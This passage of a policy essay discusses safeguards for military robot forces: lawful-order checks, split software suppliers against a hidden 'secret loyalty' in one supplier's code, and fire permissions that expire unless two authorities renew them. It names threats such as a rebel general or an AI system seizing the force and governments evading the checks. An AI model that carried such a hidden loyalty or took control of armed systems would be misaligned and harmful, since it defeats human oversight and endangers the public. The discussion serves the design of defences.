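Lawful-order safeguards would help most against coups. They could also restrain a president who went to war without the legislature's consent, but only if the law were clear. As the dispute over "hostilities" shows, a government might get around them by obtaining a legal opinion that its orders are lawful and having engineers update the software to match. *Just Security* recommends that Congress define hostilities in the statute. If the definition included uncrewed strikes, it would address the danger that robots could make it easier to go to war more directly than any rule about how they choose their targets.

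Divided control means that no single person or company can change what all the robots do. For example, an update might need approval from both the defence ministry and an independent body, and several suppliers might provide the software. If three suppliers each provided the software for a third of 50,000 robots, a secret loyalty in one supplier's software would still affect nearly 17,000, and the other robots would have to be able to oppose them. Independent approval would also delay updates that units at the front need quickly.

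A force without a central controller is hard for an enemy to switch off, but it is just as hard for its own government to stop if a rebel general or an AI system takes it over. One solution would be to make each robot's permission to fire expire unless two separate authorities renewed it. An enemy could then disarm the force by jamming the renewals, unless people delivered them by hand. The robot that guarded the crossroads needed servicing every 48 hours, so its crew could have renewed its permission then without a radio link. If robots serviced one another, crews would no longer need to make those visits.
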